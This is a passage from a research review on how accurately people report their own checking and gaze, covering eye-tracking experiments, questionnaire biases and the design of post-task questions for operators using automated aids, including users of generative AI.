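The choosers did considerably better, and better than specialists expected. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlation was still 0.75 among the rest.

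Besides introspection, choosers may have had the advantage of already knowing their own tastes. Someone who has always hated small flats knows before making any choices that size will matter to them. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in background did no better than other observers. Neither comparison rules it out, since a person can have strong and unusual tastes without much experience, and two people of the same age and background can want different homes.

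The results don't fully fit either of the older views. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected the observers to do about as well as the choosers. Ericsson and Simon had warned against asking people to sum up many trials, though they also allowed that someone who uses the same procedure every time may know the procedure without recalling any one occasion. Making a hundred similar choices from a table fits that description well. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which few people do at work.

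Farber (2026), in a college thesis on food choice, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 people named the same most important factor that their choices implied, and picking at random among the nine factors would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed many choices to measure one person's weights accurately, and they settled on 100. Some of Farber's participants may have correctly named their most important factor but been counted as wrong because the estimate from their choices was inaccurate.

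Policy capturing could also test whether operators know how much they rely on an aid, with the aid's diagnosis as one attribute and the readings as the others. But when the aid is right, the diagnosis and the readings point the same way, so the researcher can't tell from an operator's decisions which the operator followed. The researcher would need many cases in which the diagnosis and the readings conflict, and operators would soon learn to distrust an aid that was wrong so often.

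### What routine checks leave behind

An operator might accurately describe how they usually check and still be wrong about whether they checked that way at the last alarm. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that this will happen more often as checking becomes routine. They compare practice to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but hides its intermediate results. A beginner in AutoCAMS may think, "Nitrogen flow. What should it be? That's low." After hundreds of alarms, the same person may click, see that the meter looks right and click again, and only "looks right" will reach short-term memory.

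Some older experiments support this. In one that Ericsson and Simon cite, Dean and Martin (1966) had people learn pairs of items, and many did so by thinking of a linking word. People who practised for ten more trials after mastering the list reported fewer links. Wood, Shotter and Godden (1974) found that practice also affected how well people could answer unexpected questions about what the material meant, apparently because practised people had stopped attending to its meaning.

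If checking works the same way, experienced operators should be worse than recent trainees at reporting individual readings after an uneventful alarm, even if their checks are more reliable. A researcher could test this by training everyone alike, stopping some people at their fifth correct diagnosis and others at their hundredth, and asking for a reading they could not infer from the diagnosis. If both groups' logged checks are equally complete but the answers are less accurate at the hundredth diagnosis, routine has reduced what people can report.

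Operators should be able to report a surprise even after years of practice, because an unexpected number interrupts the routine and holds their attention. Researchers who question only people who noticed a problem will therefore overestimate how well people can report ordinary checks.

Skipped checks are the hardest case. An operator who decides not to check the flow meter because they are in a hurry has attended to that decision and may well remember it, but one who forgets to check it has no such memory and can only assume they did what they usually do.

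## Whether people know where they looked

An operator who says "I looked at the nitrogen flow" is reporting where their eyes went. Ericsson and Simon doubted that people could do this reliably. Researchers can check such reports with an eye tracker, and since 2013 several groups have done so, mostly with people looking at crowded pictures for a few seconds.

### One's own gaze and a stranger's

People can do better than chance at reporting where they looked without remembering it, so beating chance is too easy a test of memory. For example, someone who has just looked at a photograph of a street may remember nothing about their own gaze but know that people tend to look at faces and shop signs. If they mark the faces and signs as the places they looked, they will often be right.

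Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016), in *You think you know where you looked?*, used a harder test, comparing people's recall of their own gaze with their guesses about other people's. In one experiment participants looked for a change in a scene, and in the other they searched for an object. On a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked them where they had looked. Participants did no better at this than at guessing where somebody else would look. The comparison closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, except that the same person gives both answers.

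The following year, the same three researchers joined Ellen Kok to see whether people would remember more if they could see their own gaze. In the experiment that Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017) describe in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, 17 people searched "Where's Waldo" pictures, which are cartoons packed with tiny figures, for three seconds at a time. On a third of the trials, they then had to click twelve places where they thought they had just looked. The researchers drew circles around the clicks and around the real fixations, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was 26%, compared with 21% by chance and a ceiling of 66%. So people covered only

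(26 − 21)/(66 − 21) ≈ 11%

of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Very roughly, that is the score we would expect from someone who remembers one or two of the twelve places and guesses the rest.

On half of the trials, a bright circle about as wide as a palm at arm's length followed the person's gaze while the rest of the picture stayed dimmer. This raised the overlap only to 28%. The result suggests that marking people's gaze does little to help them remember where they looked, although they may soon stop noticing a light that is always where they are looking.

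### Two more encouraging results

Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, found that people could recognise their own fixations. Participants saw 48 photographs for 2.5 seconds each and tried to remember them. About ten minutes later they saw two copies of each photograph, one with dots marking places where they had looked and the other with decoy dots. The decoys marked random places for one group, places where the same person had looked in a different photograph for the second, and places where another person had looked in the same photograph for the third. Each group had 15 to 17 people.

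All three groups chose correctly more often than chance, but the last group was right only about 55% of the time, and many of its members thought they were guessing. The other two groups had an easier task because their decoys could fall on blank walls or in corners, where few people look. Even the last group could have chosen correctly without remembering where they looked. Foulsham and Kingstone acknowledge that someone who remembers a refrigerator in the kitchen may infer that they looked at it.

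In *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search* (Marti, Bayet and Dehaene, 2015), eleven people searched for a red T among red Ls and green Ts and Ls. Right after each search, the letters reappeared and the person clicked on every place they thought they had looked, in order. The researchers could match 55% of the real fixations to a click, but about 31% of the clicks matched no fixation.

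The researchers showed every display twice without telling participants. When they compared a person's clicks with the same person's fixations from the other showing, 53% still matched, close to the 55% for the same showing. Nearly all of the agreement about places could therefore have come from the display itself, since a person looking for a red T will mostly look at red letters both times.

The order of the clicks is better evidence of memory. On trials with three to seven matched fixations, the order people reported correlated at 0.63 with the order in which they had looked, but at only 0.11 with the order from the other showing. If people had only been reporting a fixed habit, such as always starting at the top left, the two correlations would have been similar. They must have known something about that particular search, though perhaps only that they had started on the right this time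 and worked left.

Marti and colleagues suggest that people can attend to a letter without moving their eyes to it, and that the clicks that matched nothing may have reported where their attention went. In support of this, fixations next to a false report in the sequence lasted 206 milliseconds on average, compared with 182 for those next to a correct one, as if the person had paused to examine something nearby. If so, the person had examined the letter and was wrong only about where their eyes went. This would explain some false reports from a pilot facing a row of gauges, but not those from an AutoCAMS operator who reports a reading they never opened, because there was no number on the screen to attend to.

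### The clues people use instead

Clarke, Mahon and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen suspected that people in the earlier experiments had inferred where they looked from what they were trying to do or from the objects they remembered. In their 2017 paper, *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, they tried to remove these clues.

In the first experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 32 people searched 28 crowded cartoons for something that a recorded voice described. One person might hear "at the upper right, the sphinx" while the next heard about a man near the sphinx holding a red vase. After all the searches, participants took a surprise test. They saw each picture again with two paths drawn on it, one traced by their own eyes and one by the previous participant's, and had to pick their own. They were right 77% of the time when one person had searched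 for the sphinx and the other for the man, and the man's description had not mentioned the sphinx. When both had searched for the same thing, participants did not reliably beat chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that people recognised the purpose of the search rather than the path. Paths towards different objects also look less alike, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy, but participants often chose wrongly even when the two paths were plainly different.

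This result conflicts with Foulsham and Kingstone's less than the two papers' titles suggest. Clarke and colleagues' appendix gives a separate estimate for each pairing of search instructions. When both people had searched for the same thing, nine of the ten estimates are slightly above chance, and their average is about 56%. No single estimate is distinguishable from chance, but the average is close to the earlier 55%. Both experiments are compatible with people having a faint ability to recognise their own gaze, though it would be of no practical use to someone investigating a missed reading.

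The second experiment is the closest to a questionnaire about checking. Another 32 people looked at photographs for three seconds each and then named about five objects from memory. After half of the photographs, the researchers also asked whether they had looked directly at a particular object, such as a laptop. The answers depended more on whether people had named the object than on whether they had looked at it:

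| The object in question | Said they had looked at it |
|---|---|
| Neither looked at nor named | 14% |
| Looked at but not named | 33% |
| Named but not looked at | 63% |

People seem to have reasoned that if they remembered an object, they must have looked at it. This is sensible, since people do tend to look at the objects they remember. The typical participant scored only about four percentage points higher than they would have by saying yes to every object they had named and no to all the others. About a quarter of participants scored lower than they would have by following that rule. More than a quarter would have scored higher by always saying yes, because participants had looked at about 62% of the objects they were asked about.

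Clarke and colleagues write that people have "little to no memory for what they fixated". The table supports a slightly weaker claim, because among objects they didn't name, people said yes to 33% of those they had looked at and 14% of those they hadn't. They may have remembered looking, or they may have remembered the object but left it out because the researchers had asked for only about five.

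The third experiment tested whether people can remember their gaze when they have a reason to. Twenty-eight people moved their eyes to a cross at the side of the screen, then immediately watched a replay of a single eye movement and said whether it was theirs. They knew that this question would follow every trial. On half of the trials, the cross jumped while their eyes were moving, which often forced a correction that might have made the movement easier to recognise. They were right 52% of the time on average, and only 5 of the 28 individually did better than chance. They tended to say that a movement was theirs if it went directly to the cross and not theirs if it overshot and came back, regardless of how their own eyes had moved.

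This last experiment is the least relevant to checking, because nobody asks operators to describe the path their eyes took to a meter. But the bias towards claiming the movement that looks competent may well carry over, because an operator asked whether they checked the flow meter also knows which answer would make them look competent.

### Noticing when the eyes go astray

People also fail to notice many of the times they look at the wrong thing. Clarke and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which participants tried to look at a circle of a different colour while another object suddenly appeared. They often looked at the new object first, but afterwards they were sure it had not affected where they looked. In a 2008 experiment, researchers asked after every trial, and participants reported nearly two-thirds of these errors. The errors were rarer in that experiment and may have been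 easier to notice.

The Aberdeen researchers later repeated the task with a new object that was harder to resist. People reported only about a quarter of their errors, and were more likely to notice one if their eyes had stayed on the wrong object for longer. Two of the researchers took part and also missed most of their own errors. But when people did report an error, they were right about 90% of the time. So if an operator mentions glancing at the wrong gauge, we should probably believe them, but we can't conclude much if they don't mention it.

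People may know more about their gaze than they can say. Chua and Kosovicheva (2024), in *Follow the Dot*, tested this by having seven people follow a red dot with their eyes. The dot replayed either their own gaze from an earlier search or someone else's, and it kept vanishing, so they had to anticipate where it would reappear. They were not significantly better at following their own gaze, but with only seven people, the study could have detected only a large advantage. *Awareness of gaze behaviour is limited* reports three experiments with the same kind of task, which also found no significant advantage. People did follow their own gaze more accurately when it was replayed forwards than backwards. But they might find anyone's gaze easier to follow forwards, so this difference is weak evidence that they know their own.

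Goettker, Locke and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *Sensorimotor confidence for tracking eye movements*. People followed a moving cloud of dots with their eyes and then said whether they had done so better or worse than usual. Their answers were better than chance, but less accurate than people's judgements of their hand movements. They based their answers mostly on the last few seconds of tracking. Here, too, they may have used a clue, since the cloud keeps slipping away from the centre of gaze when tracking is poor.

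### From crowded pictures to instrument panels

Operators reporting where they looked on a control panel have several advantages over people searching a cartoon. They can choose from a short list of named displays instead of marking an exact spot among hundreds of figures. They also look at a display for a reason. In Marti and colleagues' experiment, the fixations people reported were mostly on red letters, where the target might be, while the fixations they left out were not concentrated there. People seem to remember looks that were part of their plan. In *Eye Movements, Visual Search and Scene Memory, in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, people were no quicker to find an object they had happened to look at earlier for some other purpose, and some objects remained hard to find after 10 or 20 such looks.

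Operators in AutoCAMS can also remember deciding to open a reading, or the click itself. Like an AutoCAMS reading, Kok and colleagues' bright circle revealed something wherever the person looked, but nobody had to decide to turn it on. If deciding makes a look memorable, we can infer little about AutoCAMS from the poor results with the circle.

A researcher could test this by building two versions of the same panel, one that shows a reading when the operator clicks on it and one that shows it when the operator looks at it. A different group of operators would use each version and then report which readings they had seen. If the group that clicked gave much more accurate reports of which readings they had opened and skipped, the experiments with pictures would be a poor guide to panels that require clicking, though still a fair guide to a cockpit where every gauge is always in view.

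There is little evidence from people at work. Wolfe (2021), *Visual Perception*, a short article on how better imaging can make some searches worse, attributes the problem partly to our being "surprisingly bad at knowing where we have looked". In cancer screening and airport security, the examples Wolfe has in mind, someone who overestimates how much they have covered may stop too early. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging describes a study of 13 radiologists who searched 40 lung scans for small artificial nodules. They covered less than half of the lung, even counting everything within about three centimetres of their gaze as searched. Asking them to shade the parts they thought they had searched would have shown whether they were aware of the gaps.

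Other researchers tracked radiologists' eyes on abdominal scans and did ask 17 of them how they had searched. All 17 said they had not stopped after finding something, and ten said they had kept to their usual search pattern on every scan. The eye-tracking data seemed consistent with these answers. But a radiologist can answer both questions from knowing how they normally work. To test memory, the researchers would have needed to ask about a particular organ on a particular scan, preferably an organ the radiologist had missed.

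Pilots and drivers don't seem to have been tested this way either. Sarter and colleagues asked their pilots what they knew about the automation's modes. So the best evidence about named things is still Clarke and colleagues' second experiment, in which people answered from what they remembered of the scene. An operator can answer from an even better source, the standard routine.

### How to score well without remembering anything

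Suppose a panel has ten readings and the standard routine for a certain alarm is to open four of them. An operator opens each of those four 93.5% of the time, the average in the first Berlin experiment while the aid was right, and each of the other six 5% of the time, out of curiosity. After every alarm, a researcher asks the operator, who remembers nothing and always lists the standard four, which readings they opened.

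On average, the operator opens 3.74 of the four routine readings and 0.3 of the others. Their reports would score as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Readings they report correctly, opened or not | (3.74 + 5.7)/10 | 94% |
| Readings they claim to have opened that they did open | 3.74/4 | 93.5% |
| Readings they opened that they mention | 3.74/4.04 | 93% |
| Unopened readings they claim to have opened | 0.26/5.96 | 4% |
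| Skipped routine readings they claim to have opened | 0.26/0.26 | 100% |

The first four scores would satisfy most researchers, but the last shows that the operator claims, without meaning to deceive, to have opened every reading they should have opened but didn't. The false-claim rate is 100% for those readings but 4% for all the readings the operator left unopened. The 4% figure is low because it includes 5.7 readings that the operator had no reason to open or claim.

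To find out whether someone remembers, a researcher has to look at one reading at a time and compare the alarms at which the person opened it with those at which they did not:

*M* = P(reports it, if opened) − P(reports it, if not opened).

Perfect memory gives an *M* of 1. The operator who recites the routine gets 0 for every reading, because they always report the flow meter and never report the oxygen tank, whether or not they opened them. If the researcher pools all ten readings before subtracting, the same operator gets 0.93 − 0.04, or about 0.88 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The score is this high only because the operator both opens and reports the routine readings more often than the others, so it would be a mistake to read it as excellent memory. In Clarke and colleagues' second experiment, the same subtraction for objects people hadn't named gives 0.33 − 0.14, or 0.19.

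Marti and colleagues' repeated displays suggest another check. The researcher can compare an operator's report with the log for that alarm, and then with the log for a different alarm with the same fault. Someone reciting the routine will match both logs equally well. Someone with perfect memory will match the right log completely, but on the four routine readings will match the other log only

0.935² + 0.065² ≈ 88%

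of the time, if skips happen independently. The gap of 12 percentage points is the most that memory can contribute here, so partial memory would be hard to detect in a small experiment.

Skips are also rare. At this rate, an operator who deals with 18 alarms, each needing four readings, will skip fewer than five readings. A researcher would have to pool skips from many people, or ask about something operators can't work out from the routine. In AutoCAMS, a good question would be "How many times did you open the flow meter?", because operators sometimes have to reopen a reading after it disappears. The log records the answer, and an operator who knows only the routine would have to guess it.

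## How the questioning changes the answer

An operator who opened the nitrogen flow meter may forget to mention it when a researcher asks "Which readings did you open?" but say yes when asked "Did you check the nitrogen flow?" An operator who never opened it may give the same two answers. Either operator might answer differently at the end of the session, or after learning that the aid was wrong. Some of these effects are as large as the differences researchers hope to measure, and they don't all shift answers in the same direction.

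### Open questions and tick lists

An operator answering an open question has to recall each reading they checked without prompts, and may leave out any they have forgotten or think too obvious to mention. With a tick list, they only have to recognise the names. But an operator who remembers nothing can also learn from the list what a thorough check would have included.

Gama, Correia and Lunet (2009), in *Effect of questionnaire structure on recall of drug utilization*, measured how a questionnaire's format affects which medicines people report taking. They randomly assigned 32 university classes in Maputo, Mozambique, to one of two questionnaires about the previous month. One had a separate question for each of twelve kinds of medicine. The other had a single open question, preceded by the same examples. In both groups, 67.4% of students said they had taken something. Among those students,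 66.2% of those given separate questions listed two or more medicines, compared with 43.0% of those given the open question. Of all students, 14.6% of those given separate questions reported taking antibiotics, compared with 6.9% of those given the open question.

Gama and colleagues had no pharmacy records, so the extra medicines could be real ones that people forgot when asked the open question or false ones that the separate questions encouraged. The first explanation fits the details better. The format made little difference to reports of contraceptives and asthma drugs, which people tend to take regularly and are unlikely to forget. If separate questions encouraged people to say yes, these reports should have risen too, although students without asthma would be unlikely to report using an inhaler by mistake.

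The question format matters less when people only have to report whether they took any medicine. *A descriptive review of the methodologies used in household surveys* cites a study of older people in which 86% reported using a medicine when asked an open question and 91% did when given a checklist.

Tick lists are more likely to produce false reports about checking than about medicines. An operator who skipped the flow meter may easily believe they opened it, because they nearly always do, whereas a student who took no antibiotic has no similar reason to think they took one. The researcher can estimate how readily people make false claims by including an item that nobody could have checked. In AutoCAMS, the software could switch off one of the usual readings for a single alarm without telling the operators. An operator who clicked on it would find it blank, and the log would record the click.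 Anyone who later reports that it looked normal must be guessing or reconstructing. Adding an invented reading to the list would be easier, but people with hours of training would know that the simulator has no such meter.

Nartker and colleagues asked people who had been shown nothing extra whether they had noticed anything unusual, and only 7.2% said yes. Yet 67% of the airline pilots with the false fire alarm reported at least one sign of fire that was not there. The pilots had five chances to be wrong, but they also had a reason to expect those signs, while people watching squares bounce around a screen don't expect an extra shape. How often people falsely report one item is therefore a poor guide to how often they falsely report another. If the software switches off a reading that operators seldom open, few will claim to have opened it, and the researcher will underestimate how often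 operators claim to have opened routine readings that they skipped.

### During the task or after it

The AVQ comes at the moment of decision. To measure awareness throughout a task, researchers often use an older method, Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the displays, and ask participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The simulator stores the true values, so researchers can mark most answers right or wrong before the task resumes. Endsley encourages participants to guess when they are unsure. This makes the scores of cautious and confident people more comparable, but some correct answers will be lucky guesses.

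In Endsley's tests, people could answer questions for five or six minutes after a freeze without their memory noticeably fading, whereas people may forget an attribute of a letter within a second of using it. Fighter pilots may remember longer because they follow the situation continuously and will need the same information again when the simulation resumes. They can also work out some answers from others. For example, a pilot who remembers diving at an enemy can make a fair guess at their own altitude. An AutoCAMS operator may need the nitrogen flow only once, to accept or reject a diagnosis, so Endsley's results are weak evidence that a question about a single reading can wait five minutes.

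In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared three ways of assessing awareness during a military planning task: questions asked during a freeze in the task, people's ratings of their own awareness afterwards, and an interview about critical incidents. Only the answers given during a freeze correlated significantly with how well people did the task, and no two methods correlated significantly with each other.

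Delay is only one possible reason for this. The methods also differ in what people have to report, and even when people rate their own awareness immediately, they can't account for what they haven't noticed. A pilot who hasn't seen an approaching enemy can honestly rate their awareness as excellent just before the enemy shoots them down. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to ask the same questions at both times.

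Even so, the wider evidence favours asking questions during the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) brings together 14 reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measures of awareness. It finds that these questions, particularly SAGAT, have the most extensive evidence that they measure what they are supposed to, though researchers report practical difficulties in using them.

But SAGAT measures what people know, and an operator can know the nitrogen flow without having checked it if the aid's diagnosis implies the right value. Random freezes will also rarely fall just as someone accepts a recommendation. A researcher who uses SAGAT to study checking therefore has to log what operators check, and either freeze the simulation at decisions or accept many freezes with little to ask about.

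In a version for nuclear control rooms, operators answer twelve questions at each freeze, mostly about whether a plant reading such as a tank level has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The right answer is often that it has stayed the same, so researchers can count false alarms (reports of changes that didn't happen) as well as missed changes. This feature is worth copying because it helps identify operators who report changes everywhere, who catch every real change but also have many false alarms.

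In a comparison of SAGAT with a method that leaves the displays on, pausing the task and blanking the displays each affected people's awareness and workload. Researchers comparing two displays should therefore interrupt people in the same way with both.

### After people learn that the aid was wrong

In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), people read about an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while people who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the passage people considered relevant. People were largely unaware of this influence, and others whom Fischhoff asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome couldn't fully disregard it.

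Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect on people's memory of their own judgements. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they tended to recall a higher estimate than they had given.

An operator who learns that the diagnosis was wrong may go through something similar. The low nitrogen flow now looks like the most important thing on the panel, and a vague memory of looking at the meter may become a memory of thinking that something was odd. The researcher would then classify the operator as having noticed the conflict and discounted it, even though the operator had noticed nothing. But an operator who wants an excuse may claim not to have seen the number, because seeing it and carrying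 on would look worse, so we can't assume that learning the outcome always makes people claim to have seen more. A number on a meter may also be harder to revise in memory than an opinion about how likely something was.

To keep knowledge of the outcome from influencing the answers, a researcher has to collect them before revealing the outcome, which is difficult. Manzey and colleagues had to stop the simulation at the decision so that it wouldn't reveal the error. The wording of a question can also reveal the outcome. For example, a researcher who asks "Did you notice that the flow was low?" tells the participant that it was low.

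Nartker and colleagues avoided this by mentioning the extra line only after people had said whether they noticed anything. Mentioning it did not bias answers to the next question, about which side the line was on, because it gave no clue to the side. Even when a question gives no clue, people may prefer one answer. When the researchers asked whether the line had been red or blue, people leaned strongly towards blue. If the line had always been blue, some of them would have seemed to remember a colour they had only guessed.

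### When an honest answer is embarrassing

Clinicians' answers about whether they follow official guidelines can sometimes be checked against records. Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, found ten studies with comparable figures from both sources. The records included patients' charts, prescriptions, and notes by actors who had posed as patients. In 87% of the 37 comparisons, clinicians reported following the guideline more often than the records showed. The median gap was 27 percentage points.

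Poor records may explain part of the gap. A doctor who examines a patient's breasts but doesn't write it down will appear to have skipped the examination. But poor records can't explain the whole gap, because clinicians also gave inflated answers about all six practices that researchers compared with prescription data, and it is harder to prescribe a drug without leaving a record.

Adams and colleagues think that clinicians tend to give the answer that is socially desirable, or the one they think the interviewer wants. Most of the errors were overstatements, whereas forgetting should make clinicians report too little and mistakes in estimating should go in both directions. The researchers cite some general practitioners in Pakistan who probably didn't know the guidelines and who did not overstate their adherence on two practices. This is weak support, since the same doctors overstated it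 on five others. Embarrassment doesn't always inflate reports. In a study of preventing sexually transmitted diseases, clinicians reported doing less than the actors had observed on three especially sensitive practices.

We shouldn't expect a 27-point gap from the AVQ. The clinicians were estimating what they do across many patients, which makes it easier for people to flatter themselves than a question about the last two minutes does. An inflated general answer can still contain some truth. In another comparison of general practitioners' answers with medical records, doctors who said they gave advice about smoking, weight, alcohol and exercise recorded it more often, though the strength of the relationship varied a lot. Their stated blood-pressure targets were unrelated to the blood pressures their patients achieved.

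Inflated reports matter most when researchers use them to judge whether training works. Adams and colleagues note that the typical overstatement was larger than the improvement many guideline programmes achieve. People who take a course that reminds them to cross-check also learn that they are expected to say they do it, so if more of them report cross-checking afterwards, the course may have changed only their answers.

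Hospitals collect a similar report when two nurses sign to confirm that they have double-checked a drug. A nurse's signature looks the same whether she worked out the dose independently or glanced at a colleague's figure. To learn how many signatures stand for a real check, a researcher would have to watch the nurses at work, but they might check more carefully while being watched. For this reason, Adams and colleagues excluded studies that had videotaped clinicians.

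A researcher can make honesty easier by having people answer on a computer. According to *Heroin assessment in Spanish population-based studies*, people are more willing to disclose drug use to a computer than to an interviewer because they fear judgement less. This only partly solves the problem, since former heroin users told the reviewers that people also hide their use in questionnaires. Skipping a meter reading is much less shameful, so the benefit may be smaller, but it is easy to keep the person who trained the operators out of the room while they answer.

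Effort can discourage honest answers too. In *Bias in the Loop*, a study of people reviewing AI suggestions, participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in the right value for each error they flagged. A questionnaire that requires an explanation from anyone who admits skipping a reading creates the same temptation, because claiming to have opened everything is the easiest way to finish.

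### When people know that questions are coming

People who expect to have to justify their performance may change what they do as well as what they report. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 people fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The task resembled the one in Skitka's NASA report, where participants tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. The aid announced events and told participants which button to press. The researchers told some participants beforehand that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which part of it they had to justify.

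People who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their responses checked the aid more and made fewer errors. Those accountable for their speed or for following the target did not. Accountability seems to have directed people's effort towards whatever they expected to defend, because all four groups should have improved if it had made people generally more alert. Checking takes time, so people who have to justify their speed have a reason to skip it.

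Making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable for everything they do in a cockpit. But other experiments have found effects. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they weren't held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people worked with an AI agent to manage resources. The half who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the agent.

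A questionnaire about checking makes operators mildly accountable for accuracy. After answering it once, an operator knows that the researcher cares which readings they open and what those readings show. At the next alarm, they may open more readings, look longer, or memorise the numbers. The researcher would then be studying an operator who checks because they expect a questionnaire.

Endsley looked for such an effect with SAGAT and didn't find one. Six former fighter pilots flew 15 simulated missions each. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In another third, they expected there might be one but it never came, and in the rest they expected one and it came. They shot down about the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a freeze that didn't come, but the difference was not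 significant. The pilots also said they had done nothing to prepare for a freeze.

This is reassuring about SAGAT but is weak evidence about the AVQ. With only six pilots, Endsley could have missed a moderate effect, and the questions could have made pilots watch the fuel gauge more closely without changing how many enemies they shot down. More importantly, SAGAT questions cover nearly everything a pilot needs to know and come at random times, so pilots can do little to prepare for them. Endsley warns that people shift their attention towards information they know they will be tested on, and can predict a freeze if it always follows the same kind of event. If researchers gave the AVQ after every diagnosis, operators could predict what the questions would be about and when they would come.

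Many studies can therefore use only one answer from each person. Nartker and colleagues needed about 25,000 participants partly because an object is no longer unexpected once a participant has been asked about it. In the second Berlin experiment, 11 of the 88 participants followed the wrong diagnosis. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 30 people who made the error would have to train about 240.

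A researcher can collect more answers from each person in two ways. One is to question everyone after every alarm from the start and accept that the results describe people who expect questions. The other is to leave a second group unquestioned and compare the two groups' logs. If the questioned group keeps opening the same readings as the unquestioned group, for the same length of time, its later answers are probably still informative. If it starts opening more, the researcher knows how much the questionnaire changed people's checking.

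### A questionnaire for AutoCAMS, written badly and then well

Suppose an operator in AutoCAMS accepts a wrong diagnosis that the low nitrogen flow contradicted. A bad questionnaire would have the researcher who trained the operator read out the questions at the end of the session. It would be better to show the questions on the operator's screen, one per screen, as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the diagnosis, and to prevent the operator from going back to change an earlier answer.

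| Bad question | Better question | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "The last diagnosis was wrong. Did you realise?" | "Which fault did the aid name?" (a list of all the faults) | The operator doesn't learn the outcome, and the researcher can identify anyone who misread the diagnosis. |
| "We told you to cross-check. Did you check everything you needed to?" | "Which readings did you open after the last alarm? People often open only some of them." (an empty box) | Nobody has to admit to breaking a rule, and there is no list to copy. |
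| "Did you check the nitrogen flow?" | "Did you open each of these?" (every reading in the simulator, including one that was switched off) | The list catches readings that the operator forgot to type. The flow no longer stands out, and the switched-off reading gives a measure of false claims. |
| "Was the nitrogen flow too low?" | "What did these displays show: below standard, standard or above standard?" (three readings, in random order) | The bad question suggests its own answer. |
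| "How carefully do you usually check?" | "How many times did you open the flow meter after the last alarm?" | The researcher can compare the new answer with the log, and the operator can't easily infer it from habit. |
| "If you skipped anything, explain why." | None | The operator can avoid the work by denying that they skipped anything, and may not know the reason anyway. |

Putting the empty box before the question about values is a compromise. People probably forget what a display showed sooner than they forget which displays they opened, which favors asking about the values first. But the values question names three of the readings, and an operator who has seen those names can type them into the empty box without remembering anything. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether people took in the low number should ask about the values first and drop the empty box.

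The question about values has no "don't remember" option because cautious people would choose it even when they had a fair idea of the answer, and people in a hurry would choose it to save time. Instead, everyone picks a value and then says whether they remembered it or guessed. The researcher can see from the log that some people never opened the flow meter, so their answers must be guesses. If nine out of ten of those people choose "standard", the researcher knows that "standard" is the usual guess and can treat the same answer with caution when it comes from someone who did open the meter.

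## What misreported checking does to studies of people overseeing AI

AutoCAMS logs every reading an operator opens, so its logs can reveal a false answer about checking. An office worker who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract leaves no such record. They might check the summary by opening the contract in another window, phoning a colleague, or noticing that a figure can't be right. Researchers can ask about all of these checks but can usually record only one or two.

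### Asking people who use AI at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with it and answered yes or no when asked whether they had thought critically about each one. They said yes for 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

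The researchers had no record of what anyone did, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Before answering, participants read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. The examples were meant to help people recognise critical thinking in their own work, but they also showed what a conscientious user does, which may have encouraged people to say yes. But anyone in a hurry had a reason to say no, because people who said yes then had to describe what they did and any obstacles they met, while people who said no only had to explain why not.

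People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. They may have checked less, or they may have been more willing to admit not checking because they saw nothing wrong with trusting an AI they thought was very good at the task. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the written answers are better evidence than the yes-or-no answers. One teacher described generating a picture for a lesson on hand washing, noticing that it had no soap dispensers, and changing the prompt. That detail would be hard to invent from a general idea of how careful people work. Lee and colleagues also give a good reason to ask people how they checked. Someone who uses an AI's draft unchanged may have read it closely and judged it good, and the finished document wouldn't show this.

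Questions about general habits are less informative. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated their agreement with statements about how they use AI, on a scale where about 3 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The average was 3.41 for often double-checking AI answers and 3.10 for assuming answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. Either answer would be hard to disprove with a log. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most of the physicians who spoke to researchers described their approach to AI-written notes as "trust but verify". Yet one physician assumed that the tool was accurate in languages the physician didn't speak.

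### Following people's browsers

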